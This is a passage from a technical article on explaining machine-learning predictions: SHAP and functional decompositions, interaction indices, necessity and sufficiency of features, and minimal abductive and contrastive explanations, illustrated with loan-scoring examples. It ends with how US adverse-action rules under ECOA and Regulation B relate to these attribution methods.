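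A feature's main effect and its share of the interactions can cancel completely in its SHAP value. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) gives the example $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. At $(1,\,-0.7)$, the marginal SHAP value of $x_1$ is 0 because its main effect is 0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4. A reader who sees only the zero may think $x_1$ is irrelevant, but the output falls at a rate of 0.4 as $x_1$ rises.

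A component is also a function, so one can plot it over all the values of its features. This recovers the difference between the two lenders that the vector $(1/2,\,1/2)$ concealed. If savings and payment history are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, marginal removal gives payment history these main effects:

$$\tfrac12x_2^2-\tfrac16\quad\text{and}\quad\tfrac12(3x_2-2x_2^2)-\tfrac5{12}.$$

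The first lender's curve rises all the way, while the second lender's peaks at 3/4 and then falls. At $(1,1)$ the second curve's slope is −1/2, and the interaction contributes another −1/2, for a full slope of −1. With a zero baseline, both main effects would be flat at 0, and the applicant would have to look at the interaction surface instead.

Hiabu and colleagues decomposed a boosted-tree model of bicycle rentals. Rentals peak at commuting hours. The working-day feature has no main effect, but it interacts strongly with the hour, because working days have more rentals in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. Ranking features by average absolute SHAP value gives the working-day feature some importance but doesn't show that all of it comes from interactions.

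### One constraint behind plots, SHAP and feature removal

Hiabu and colleagues derive the marginal decomposition from a single constraint on the components. For every set of features $S$,

$$\sum_{T\,:\,T\cap S\neq\varnothing}\int f_T(x_T)\,p_S(x_S)\,dx_S=0,$$

where $p_S$ is the joint distribution of the features in $S$. In words, if one averages over the features in $S$, all the components that involve any of those features cancel out, and only the others remain. They prove that exactly one decomposition satisfies the constraint.

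Dividing each interaction in this decomposition equally among its features gives marginal SHAP values. Adding a feature's main effect to the constant gives its **partial dependence plot**, a standard graph of the average prediction as that feature varies and the others keep their usual distribution. Averaging over a feature eliminates exactly the components that contain it, so deleting those components removes the feature's effects from a trained model. For the loan score with 0/1 features, deleting the components that contain payment history leaves $\tfrac14+(\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac14)=\tfrac12x_1$.

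Hiabu and colleagues tried this on simulated salaries. Men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30, each hour added one unit of pay, and men received 20 units more than women for the same hours. The trained model predicted a median gap of 29.79 between men and women. Retraining it without the sex column left the gap at 29.79, because working hours served as a proxy for sex. Deleting the original model's components that involved sex reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 units that the difference in hours explains.

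The method removes the direct effect of sex but keeps its effect through working hours, so it helps only if one considers that remaining effect acceptable. It also relies on the model's predictions for women with typically male hours and men with typically female hours, who are rare in these data. On real census data, the gap fell from 0.13 to 0.05, but retraining without the sex column had already reduced it to 0.07.

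### Two choices that organise the methods

Fumagalli and colleagues place existing methods on a grid. One dimension is how much of the data distribution enters the explanation, which depends on the removal rule, and the other is how much of each interaction is credited to a feature. The *pure* effect of a feature is its main effect alone, the *partial* effect adds the feature's Shapley share of each interaction, and the *full* effect adds all of each interaction instead. For the applicant with 0/1 features, these effects are 1/4, 3/8 and 1/2.

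| | Baseline removal | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | ArchAttribute (for groups) | partial dependence plot | M plot (the conditional version of partial dependence) |
| Partial | Baseline Shapley | KernelSHAP | SHAP as first defined |
| Full | occlusion | permutation test | PredDiff |

The same grid applies to the model's error and the variance of its output as well as to single predictions, so it also covers the permutation test. LIME fits the grid only loosely because its weights depend on distance. Gradient methods fit only partly because some of them use individual Taylor terms.

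In a synthetic test, Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a correctly specified model to $2x_1+2x_2+2x_3+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ and explained the input $(1,1,1,1)$. The fourth feature was noise. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of features, conditional removal gave all four almost the same pure effect. The exact values are 6.5 for each of the three features in the formula and about 6.4 for the noise feature. The full effects under conditional removal were small because each feature can largely be predicted from the other three. The correlation doesn't affect baseline removal. With a zero baseline, $x_1$ has a pure effect of 2, a partial effect of 2.83 and a full effect of 4.

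Their test on a language model shows how a comparison along the grid can expose an interaction. The model rated the sentiment of "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1. The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive Shapley value. The pairs "bad, but" and "but, enjoyable" had strongly positive interactions, which makes sense because "but" can reverse the negative opinion before it.

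A third experiment used the variance of a model of Californian house prices. Latitude and longitude were each important but had a negative interaction, which Fumagalli and colleagues interpret as redundancy. If the features were independent, the interaction would be a variance and couldn't be negative, so the result reflects the correlation between the coordinates as well as the model.

Fumagalli and colleagues turn the framework into four questions for users: whether to explain one prediction or the model overall; whether to get results for single features, groups, or interactions; how much of the data distribution to include; and how much of the interactions to include. To answer them, users must state choices that they would otherwise leave to a software package, but the questions don't show which answers suit which purpose. For example, an applicant who wants to know how losing her guarantor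 would change her score needs the full effect, with "no guarantor" as the baseline. The Shapley value is the wrong choice for her, although it is the most popular one. It also takes the most computation, since an exact Shapley value requires all $2^n$ values of the game, while a pure or full effect for one feature requires two.

### Reporting some of the interactions

One can report main effects and interactions up to a chosen size, which gives more detail than one number per feature but less than the whole decomposition. **Interaction indices** are rules for assigning values to groups of features, and they differ in how they account for the interactions above that size.

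Bordt and von Luxburg define *n-Shapley values*, which cover groups of up to $n$ features. For $n=1$ they are the ordinary Shapley values, and when $n$ equals the number of features they are the full decomposition. For $n=2$, a pair's value is a weighted average of its interaction over the possible sets of other available features, with weights similar to those in the Shapley value. The method then subtracts half of each pair's value from the Shapley value of each feature in the pair, which keeps the total the same. For larger $n$, the corrections use the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins $1,\,-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac16$.

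The *Shapley-Taylor* index instead gives the smaller groups exactly their own components and assigns the remainder to the largest groups it reports. *Faith-Shap* adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's weighted least-squares fit. For the product $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ at $(1,1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the only nonzero component is the four-way interaction, which is 1. Reporting features and pairs gives:

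| Rule | Each of the 4 features | Each of the 6 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/4 | not reported |
| n-Shapley, $n=2$ | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 |

Every row adds up to 1. The negative entries are easy to misread, because switching a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers this model's output. Shapley-Taylor gives no negative entries, but it assigns 1/6 to each pair even though no pair has any effect without the other two features.

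The rules agree if the explanation is detailed enough. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that when a model has no interactions among more than $n$ features, all three indices of order $n$ return the components of the decomposition exactly. This holds for marginal removal, and for conditional removal if the features are independent. Enouen and Liu describe the case $n=1$, where SHAP values give the heights of an additive model's curves. In a check on US census data, KernelSHAP values for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's true curve, including its steps.

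n-Shapley values change with $n$ only if the model has larger interactions, so they can also be used to detect those interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average number of features per group in the decomposition, weighting each group by the magnitude of its component, for four kinds of classifier on four small datasets. Additive models were nearly as accurate as the others. The nearest-neighbour classifier had very high degrees of interaction and was often less accurate than the additive model. Its predictions are still easy to explain by showing the neighbours that determined them, so a model with many interactions isn't necessarily hard to understand.

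### Dependent features and uniqueness

In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed an alternative to marginal and conditional removal for decomposing a model with dependent features. Each component must be uncorrelated with every function of any smaller group of its own features, so an interaction contains nothing that a function of fewer of those features could represent.

In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give the first explicit formula for this decomposition when the features are categorical and arbitrarily dependent. They build each component from functions that equal 1, −1 or 0 divided by the probability of the observed feature values, and they find each function's weight by solving a system of linear equations. The solution is unique if and only if every combination of feature values has a positive probability.

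When this decomposition is unique, it avoids both faults of the usual removal rules. If the model is again $x_1$, with each value equally common, but $x_2$ matches $x_1$ only 90% of the time, conditional SHAP gives $(0.3,\,0.2)$ at $(1,1)$. Hooker's rule leaves only the constant and the main effect of $x_1$, so dividing each component equally among its features gives $(0.5,\,0)$. The unused feature $x_2$ gets zero attribution, and the calculation uses only combinations of feature values that occur.

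If $x_2$ is an exact copy, the advantage disappears, because one can assign the main effect to either column. The algorithm of Ferrere and colleagues goes through the candidate functions in a fixed order, from small groups to large, and keeps each one that adds something new. In their test, the model is the sign of $x_1-x_2+0.5x_3$, and $x_3$ always equals $x_2$. The algorithm assigns nothing to $x_3$, although the formula uses it, and would assign nothing to $x_2$ if the two columns were in the opposite order.

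An interaction can also disappear when combinations of features are missing from the data. If no applicant has both a guarantor and collateral, a constant and two main effects can reproduce any scores on the three remaining combinations. The decomposition then has no interaction, even if the model would give an applicant with both a score that differs from the sum of those terms. Ferrere and colleagues regard this ambiguity as a property of the data and leave open how to choose between equally valid decompositions.

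### Too many terms

A model with 10 features has 1,024 components, and one with 30 has more than a billion. The calculation is easier for a boosted ensemble of shallow decision trees, because each tree uses only a few features. Hiabu and colleagues decompose each tree separately and add the results. If one tree uses two features and another uses three others, this takes 10 averages instead of 31.

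Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate from samples. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction. With up to a million samples per average, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect the presence of a seven-way interaction. Too few samples also produced spurious effects for smaller groups of features.

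A short decomposition captures far more of some models than of others. On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features, Ferrere and colleagues reproduced a classifier's predictions almost perfectly from main effects alone, in 0.3 seconds. For a network that classified handwritten digits, main effects explained 54% of the variance. Using 10,000 terms raised this to 86% but took 15 minutes. For a model that classified poker hands, main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance, because the value of a card depends on the rest of the hand. A Shapley value for one card in that model therefore consists almost entirely of shares of interactions.

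## Necessary and sufficient features: joining attributions with counterfactuals

Splitting an interaction into shares can hide whether both features are needed or either one is enough. Suppose one lender approves applicants with a guarantor *and* collateral, and another approves applicants with a guarantor *or* collateral. An applicant has both, the baseline is someone with neither, and approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0.

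Under the AND rule, the applicant needs both features to get the loan. Under the OR rule, either feature is enough, so she could lose one and still get the loan. The Shapley value is $(1/2,\,1/2)$ in both cases, because completeness and symmetry allow no other attribution. The functional decomposition distinguishes the two rules. Under AND, both main effects are 0 and the interaction is +1, while under OR, both main effects are 1 and the interaction is −1.

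A set of feature values is **sufficient** for a decision if everyone who shares those values gets the same decision, whatever their other features are. A feature value is **necessary** if changing it would change the decision, which depends on what we assume about the other features. Under the OR rule, someone with a guarantor and no collateral needs her guarantor if the rest of her application stays as it is, but not if she could offer collateral instead.

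Two simple summaries come close to measuring necessity and sufficiency. Occlusion gives $(1,1)$ under AND and $(0,0)$ under OR, so it shows which features are necessary when the replacement is the baseline. Adding each feature alone to the baseline gives $(0,0)$ under AND and $(1,1)$ under OR, so it shows which features are enough to get the baseline applicant approved. Neither summary covers applicants who differ from the baseline in other ways.

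### Sufficiency and necessity as probabilities

In a model with many features, hardly any small set of values guarantees the decision. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, therefore replace the guarantee with a probability. The user states a context, which is a distribution of alternative inputs $z$, and a list of factors, which are yes/no conditions such as "has a guarantor". For a factor $c$ and a decision $y$,

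$$PS(c,y)=P\bigl(f(z)=y\mid c(z)=1\bigr),\qquad PN(c,y)=P\bigl(c(z)=1\mid f(z)=y\bigr).$$

The probability of sufficiency, $PS$, is the share of people with a guarantor who get the loan. The probability of necessity, $PN$, is the share of people with the loan who have a guarantor. These are, respectively, the precision and recall of a rule that predicts approval for everyone with a guarantor and no one else.

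With all four combinations equally likely, the guarantor has $PS=1/2$ and $PN=1$ under AND, and $PS=1$ and $PN=2/3$ under OR. These values depend on the context as well as the rule. If only 10% of applicants have a guarantor and 90% have collateral, independently of each other, $PS$ under AND rises to 0.9 and $PN$ under OR falls to 0.11.

There is more than one way to express necessity as a probability. "Everyone approved has a guarantor" and "everyone without a guarantor is rejected" are logically equivalent, but the corresponding probabilities can differ. Under OR with equal chances, two thirds of the approved applicants have a guarantor, but only half of those without one are rejected. Watson and colleagues define necessity by the first number. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's older definition, from his work on causation, is the probability that the outcome would change if the cause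 were taken away, which is closer to the second.

Their algorithm, LENS, also needs an order of preference among factors (shorter ones first, for example) and a threshold $\tau$. It goes through the factors from most to least preferred, skips any factor if it has already accepted one preferred to it, estimates $PS$ for the rest by sampling, and keeps those that reach $\tau$. It then reports the share of cases with decision $y$ that the accepted factors together cover. With $\tau=0.9$ and equal chances, it returns one factor for the AND rule, "guarantor and collateral", and two for the OR rule, "guarantor" and "collateral". Both answers cover all approvals, and they show an applicant whether one item is enough or both are needed, which can't be determined from $(1/2,\,1/2)$.

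Watson and colleagues use $PS$ to connect several kinds of explanation. Anchors, which looks for an if-then rule under which the prediction rarely changes, scores its rules by this probability. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that is sufficient for the *opposite* decision. The value function in SHAP, at least for a yes/no decision, is the probability that the decision stays the same when the features in $S$ keep their values. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution to sufficiency, and it doesn't show which sets of features are sufficient.

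In tests on German credit data and spam emails, the feature sets that LENS chose had a higher $PS$ than the same number of top-ranked SHAP features. This was almost inevitable because LENS searches for high $PS$ and SHAP doesn't. The comparison with Anchors is fairer because both methods had the same target of 0.9. On 100 credit applicants, Anchors missed the target for 14% and LENS for none.

### Causes of a decision

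*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) starts from the philosophy of actual causation, which concerns the causes of particular events. A feature value is a **but-for cause** of a decision if changing it alone would change the decision. It is an **actual cause** if changing it would change the decision under some setting of the other features. Under the OR rule, the applicant with both collateral and a guarantor has no single but-for cause for her approval. But her guarantor is an actual cause, because her approval would depend on it if she had no collateral.

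They call an explanation ideal if it is necessary and sufficient in every context. Real models rarely allow this, so they score explanations by two probabilities. $\alpha$ is the probability that the feature value is a cause of the decision, given that both occurred. $\beta$ is the probability that the decision occurs when the feature is set to that value and the others vary. On their account, counterfactual methods are about $\alpha$ with but-for causes, and LIME and SHAP are about $\beta$.

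A model from their appendix shows how far the two can diverge. It approves a loan if $0.45x_1+0.1x_2\ge0.5$, and the applicant has $x_1=x_2=1$. She would be denied if $x_2$ fell below 0.5, so $x_2$ is a but-for cause. With the median applicant as the baseline, SHAP gives $(1,0)$, because moving $x_2$ from 1 to its median of 0.5 never changes the decision. If $x_1=1$, the score still reaches the threshold, and if $x_1$ is at its median, the score is too low with either value of $x_2$. With the whole training set as the reference, SHAP gives $(0.69,\,0.28)$.

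### When changing one feature changes others

Both frameworks so far can treat features as separate switches. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, want to know what would have happened if something about the person had been different, including the knock-on effects on her other features. Their system, LEWIS, computes two scores within any group of people the user chooses:

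- *Necessity*: among people who have the feature value and were approved, the probability that they would have been rejected without it.
- *Sufficiency*: among people who lack the feature value and were rejected, the probability that they would have been approved with it.

In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, a rejected applicant would have had a 28% chance of approval if her loan had been for furniture, and an approved applicant would have had a 53% chance of rejection with a worse credit history. A feature the model doesn't use can score above zero if it affects one the model does use. The method deliberately violates the dummy property because Galhotra and colleagues want audits to catch sensitive features that act through proxies.

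Past decisions alone don't determine these scores. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would get a loan if all had a good credit history, and 30 would if all had a bad one. If a good history never hurts anyone, the 30 are among the 80, and the outcome depends on credit history for the other 50. Its necessity is then $50/80=62.5\%$ and its sufficiency $50/70\approx71\%$, provided that nothing else about the applicants is related to their credit history. If a good history can hurt, the two groups may overlap by as few as 10 people, so necessity could be as high as 87.5% and sufficiency as high as 100%. LEWIS gives exact values if it assumes that improvements never hurt, and otherwise gives ranges like these. Either way, it needs a diagram of which features cause which. Someone who can run the model on both versions of each application can count the overlap directly, and then needs causal assumptions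 only for how changing credit history would affect other features.

The three frameworks define necessity and sufficiency differently. The table below gives the guarantor's values under each framework for the applicant with both assets, assuming that the four combinations are equally likely and neither feature affects the other. The row for Mothilal and colleagues uses $\beta$ and, for but-for causes, $\alpha$ at the applicant's own input.

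| Framework | AND: sufficiency | AND: necessity | OR: sufficiency | OR: necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Mothilal and colleagues | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Galhotra and colleagues | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

They disagree only about necessity under the OR rule, and all three numbers are right because they answer different questions. Two thirds of the people with loans have a guarantor. This applicant would keep her loan without her guarantor, because she also has collateral. Half of the people who have both a guarantor and a loan would lose the loan without the guarantor. An explanation that calls a feature "67% necessary" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which question the number answers.

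### Are the top-ranked features necessary or sufficient?

Mothilal and colleagues tested this for LIME and SHAP on data about incomes (8 features), LendingClub loans (8) and German credit applicants (20), using 200 test inputs from each. To measure necessity, they let a counterfactual generator change only one feature and recorded the share of requested counterfactuals it found. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed, let all the others change, and recorded how much this share fell compared with letting every feature change. One of the two generators, DiCE, looks for several counterfactuals at once and rewards variety among them.

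On the German credit data, none of the top three features reached 50% necessity, and many stayed below 30%. The features outside the top three reached almost 100% when changed together. Sufficiency was near zero on the income and German credit data. On LendingClub, sufficiency with DiCE stayed below 20% even for the top feature, a loan grade that the company assigns as an indicator of repayment.

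These numbers make LIME and SHAP look worse than they are. The comparison on the German data is between changing one feature and changing seventeen at once. The necessity measure also requires up to eight different counterfactuals, and a feature with few values can't provide that many. A yes/no feature has only one other value, so its score can't exceed 12.5% when eight are required. The loan grade has seven levels, so its ceiling is 75%. When only one counterfactual was required, changing LIME's top feature on LendingClub produced one almost every time.

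The sufficiency test is stricter than the definition of $\beta$ it is meant to measure. If fixing a feature preserves the decision for 99% of the alternatives, $\beta$ is 0.99. But a generator that searches for exceptions may find one among the remaining 1% and reduce the measured sufficiency to zero. In a model that uses twenty features, few could pass such a test.

Necessity mostly followed the rankings, but a high rank still did not guarantee that changing the feature would change the decision. In a hospital admission model with 222 features, LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) likewise found that many common methods fail to identify necessary or sufficient features reliably. It proposes an adjustable trade-off between the two criteria, which identified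 important sets of features that either criterion alone would miss.

### Turning counterfactuals into attributions

Counting how often each feature changes across a set of counterfactuals also gives an attribution. Mothilal and colleagues found that these counts can differ greatly from LIME and SHAP rankings. On the German credit data, with counterfactuals generated by DiCE, their correlation with LIME and SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. This is probably partly because DiCE favours diverse sets of counterfactuals, which leads it to change features it hasn't used yet.

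Conversely, *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses a set of counterfactuals as the reference distribution for SHAP. The attribution then compares a rejected applicant with similar people who would have been approved, rather than with the population. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that Shapley values and counterfactual frequencies are the same under some conditions on the counterfactuals.

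This should hold for counterfactuals that make no unnecessary changes. Suppose a counterfactual changes $k$ features, and no smaller group of those changes would have altered the decision. If we start from the counterfactual and restore the applicant's own values one at a time, the first restoration brings back the original decision, because the remaining changes aren't enough to alter it. Each of the $k$ features is restored first in $1/k$ of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of $1/k$. Averaging these values over several counterfactuals gives how often each feature changes, with the credit for each counterfactual split equally among the features it changes.

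This makes the attribution more relevant to an applicant who wants a different decision, but it doesn't restore the information that a single vector leaves out. For the applicant with both assets, the AND rule has two such counterfactuals, one without the guarantor and one without the collateral, while the OR rule has only one, without either. The attribution is again $(1/2,\,1/2)$ for both rules. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* also acknowledges that users need extra information about which way to change each feature.

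### Minimal reasons and their duality

Other work keeps the strict logical definitions and uses automated reasoning to find every explanation that meets them. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) uses two kinds of explanation. An **abductive explanation** is a minimal sufficient set of features: their values guarantee the decision, and the values of any smaller subset do not. A **contrastive explanation** is a minimal set of features whose values could be changed to alter the decision while the rest stay fixed. It identifies which features to change, whereas a counterfactual explanation also gives their new values.

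The table adds a third rule, for an applicant with a guarantor, savings and collateral.

| Approval rule | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
|---|---|---|
| guarantor and collateral | {guarantor, collateral} | {guarantor}, {collateral} |
| guarantor or collateral | {guarantor}, {collateral} | {guarantor, collateral} |
| guarantor, or both savings and collateral | {guarantor}, {savings, collateral} | {guarantor, savings}, {guarantor, collateral} |

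In every row, each set on the right shares at least one feature with every set on the left, but would no longer do so if it lost any of its features. Such a set is called a minimal hitting set. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the contrastive explanations are always the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, and vice versa.

They derive the theorem from a 1987 result on diagnosing faulty systems, but it also has a short direct proof. If a sufficient set shared no feature with some contrastive set, one could hold the sufficient set fixed and still change the decision, which contradicts sufficiency. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every contrastive set, then holding it fixed leaves no complete contrastive set among the remaining features. Changing those features therefore cannot alter the decision, so the fixed set is sufficient. It follows that the minimal sufficient sets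 are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive set.

So the complete list of answers to "why was I approved?" determines the complete list of answers to "what could have got me rejected?", and vice versa. If a contrastive explanation contains only one feature, that feature is a but-for cause. The but-for causes are exactly the features that appear in every sufficient set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive one. Researchers call such a feature **relevant** to the decision, and any other feature irrelevant.

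Ignatiev and colleagues enumerated all explanations for boosted trees on six datasets. Contrastive explanations outnumbered abductive ones but contained fewer features. On German credit data, the average applicant had 59.2 abductive explanations with about 7.5 features each, and 66.8 contrastive ones with about 3.6.

Contrastive explanations also helped make sense of SHAP's output. For a model trained to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, SHAP highlighted some pixels at the edge of the image for no obvious reason. Many of these pixels were contrastive explanations on their own, so changing one of them was enough to reverse the classification. The image generator tended to leave a few grey pixels at the edge, and the model had learned to use them. Over 100 images, 40% of SHAP's top pixels belonged to the smallest contrastive explanations. Random choice would give about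 8%, although that is a weak baseline, since both methods probably avoid pixels that never vary.

### SHAP can rank an irrelevant feature first

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have used these definitions to argue against Shapley values. Most earlier criticism was of software that approximates the values, but *Explainability is NOT a Game* also criticizes the exact values, because they can rank features in the wrong order. The first demonstrations relied on an exhaustive search through possible functions, which *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes works for only a few features.

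An ordinary lending rule can produce this effect. Suppose a lender approves everyone without a past default, but requires applicants with one to have a guarantor, collateral and savings. An applicant with a past default has all three, so the lender approves her. These three features form the only minimal sufficient set, because together they guarantee approval whether or not she has defaulted. Her past default is logically irrelevant, and erasing it would not change the decision.

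Let all 16 combinations be equally likely. Learning of the default lowers the probability of approval from 9/16 to 1/8 if nothing else is known, from 5/8 to 1/4 if one asset is known, and from 3/4 to 1/2 if two are known. It has no effect once all three are known. The SHAP value of the default is the average of these four changes, $-17/64\approx-0.27$. Each of the three assets gets $15/64\approx0.23$, so the default has the largest absolute value even though it made no difference to her decision.

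Whether SHAP has failed here depends on how the reader interprets the number. Someone who knew only that an applicant had defaulted should expect a rejection, and −0.27 measures that kind of evidence correctly. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the default hurt *this* application, or that removing it from the applicant's record would help her.

A different value function can repair some of these cases. Suppose a lender sorts people into numbered risk bands. Everyone with a guarantor goes into band 1. Among the rest, homeowners go into band 0 and everyone else into band 4. For a homeowner with a guarantor, the guarantor alone determines the band. But if all four combinations of the two features are equally likely, SHAP gives the guarantor 0 and home ownership $-1/2$, because it averages the band numbers. If $v(S)$ is instead the probability that the applicant stays in the same band,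 as Watson and colleagues define it, the guarantor gets $1/2$ and home ownership gets 0.

That repair doesn't help with the applicant with the past default, because her value function is already the probability of the same decision. A stricter value function fixes her case by setting $v(S)$ to 1 if the features in $S$ are sufficient for the decision and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets credit only when it completes a sufficient set. Irrelevant features always get zero and relevant ones always get a positive number. The three assets get 1/3 each and the default gets 0.

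With this repair, however, a feature set that preserves the decision in 99.9% of cases counts no more than an empty one. The repair also doesn't show how features combine, since the AND rule and the OR rule both still give $(1/2,\,1/2)$.

### Choosing a reference, and choosing among answers

Logical definitions also depend on a choice of reference. The condition "whatever the other features are" covers every possible combination of values, including combinations that nobody has. Suppose a model uses only one of two identical columns. The column it uses is the only minimal sufficient set over all combinations, but either column is sufficient if only real applicants count. Deciding which combinations count is the same as choosing between removal rules.

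Sometimes the reference is a single replacement value. Watson and colleagues studied a film review, "read book forget movie", that a model wrongly rated as positive. The model also rated the usual token for unknown words as positive, so they used the word "plate" as the replacement instead. Replacing any one of "read", "forget" or "movie" with "plate" was enough to turn the rating negative. Another replacement word would give a different explanation, and the review doesn't determine which word is right.

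A causal model has an even larger effect. For one rejected credit applicant aged 23, LENS proposed changes such as getting a highly skilled job, at a cost of at least 1, when it treated the features as independent. When it used a causal model in which age affects other features, the lowest-cost change was turning 24, at a cost of 0.07. But the sufficiency threshold $\tau$ was 0 in this example, so it doesn't show that waiting a year would usually work. By contrast, when LEWIS was tested on 1,000 rejected applicants, every recommendation had more than a 90% chance of success, at the lowest possible cost. However, the data were synthetic and LEWIS had the correct causal diagram, which a real lender would have to guess.

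The search for minimal sets can also be slow. LENS examines every subset of the features, so its creators first group the raw data, for example by dividing an email into ten parts such as sender and subject. For the logical methods, finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can do it in practice. Difficulty also depends on the model and the question. According to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), one can list all contrastive explanations of a single decision tree in polynomial time, but not all its minimal sufficient sets. For the boosted trees on German credit data, listing all the explanations took Ignatiev and colleagues 17 seconds per applicant on average and over three minutes in the worst case. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) requires only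 that a set preserve the decision with at least a chosen probability, and proves a similar duality for such sets.

Even with unlimited computing power, somebody has to choose which explanation to give. An applicant can't use 59 minimal sufficient sets, and whoever picks one of them decides which features she hears about. LENS chooses according to the user's order of preference. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that people may prefer contrastive explanations because they are shorter. Counterfactual methods usually pick the closest counterfactual, but the closest counterfactuals for two nearly identical people can point in opposite directions, as the circle example showed.

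The number of explanations can grow very quickly. If a lender approves anyone who meets at least ten of twenty conditions, an applicant who meets all twenty has 184,756 minimal sufficient sets and 167,960 contrastive ones. A person would describe the lender's rule in one sentence, but neither list contains that sentence, because it describes the rule as a whole. The Shapley value is much shorter. It gives each condition 1/20 when the baseline is someone who meets none of them, but it would also give each condition 1/20 if the lender required only one condition, or all twenty.

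## What the theorems imply for legally required reasons

A lender that refuses an applicant often must by law tell her why. It can't send her dozens of minimal sufficient sets, so it has to pick a few reasons. Which ones it should pick depends on what the law is meant to help her learn, and American and European law differ on this.

### What American law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

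The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation B. Its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to disclose every principal reason and to accurately describe factors they actually considered or scored. If a lender rejects an applicant because of the age of her car, it must tell her so, even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a debt. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that hers was too short. The regulation sets no number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

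An applicant may also get a second list if the lender relied on a credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them). The Act's definition of these factors says they are listed in order of their effect on the score, so here the law does require a ranking. The second list explains the credit score, not the lender's decision, and the CFPB warns that it doesn't replace the first. The two lists can differ without either being wrong. For example, the lender may have refused the applicant because of her income, which the credit score may not use.

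The CFPB withdrew two circulars about these notices on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) dealt with the proper use of the CFPB's sample forms. Withdrawing a circular doesn't change the regulation, and the commentary contains no exemption for complex models.

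The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself in April 2026. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (National Law Review, 2026) lists core changes on discrimination, statements that discourage applicants, and special-purpose credit programs, but none on the statement of reasons. The amendments took effect on July 21, two days before the agency updated its examination procedures (*CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures*, National Law Review, 2026).

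### Two lawful comparisons, two main reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with a group's average for that factor, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest below it. The group can be all applicants, or only those whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score.

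Suppose a lender scores people by $2a+3b$, where $a$ is years in the current job and $b$ is savings in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone with at least 25 points. An applicant with $(3,4)$ has $6+12=18$ points, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant has $(6,5)$, and the average among those just approved is $(4,6)$.

| Comparison group | Points lost on job length | Points lost on savings | Main reason |
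|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 12 − 6 = 6 | 15 − 12 = 3 | job length |
| Just approved | 8 − 6 = 2 | 18 − 12 = 6 | savings |

Both rows follow the commentary exactly, so the lender can lawfully tell her that her main problem was either her short time in the job or her savings.

A better attribution method wouldn't settle which feature counts most against an applicant, because that also depends on the baseline. On a linear score, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley all return $(-6,\,-3)$ when the baseline is the average applicant and $(-2,\,-6)$ when it is the average just-approved applicant.

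With only two factors, the harm is small because the notice can list both. But suppose the score has three more factors, and she loses 5 points on each compared with either group. A lender that stops at four reasons will then leave out savings under the first comparison and job length under the second. She would never learn that she lost up to 6 points on the missing factor under the other comparison.

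### The official methods are themselves attributions

Traditional scorecards give points for each factor separately and add them up. For such a score, the shortfall on a factor is the group's average points minus the applicant's points. Apart from the sign, this is exactly the marginal SHAP value with that group as the baseline. (The lender has to average the points of everyone in the group. Scoring one average person gives a different answer if the points don't rise in a straight line.)

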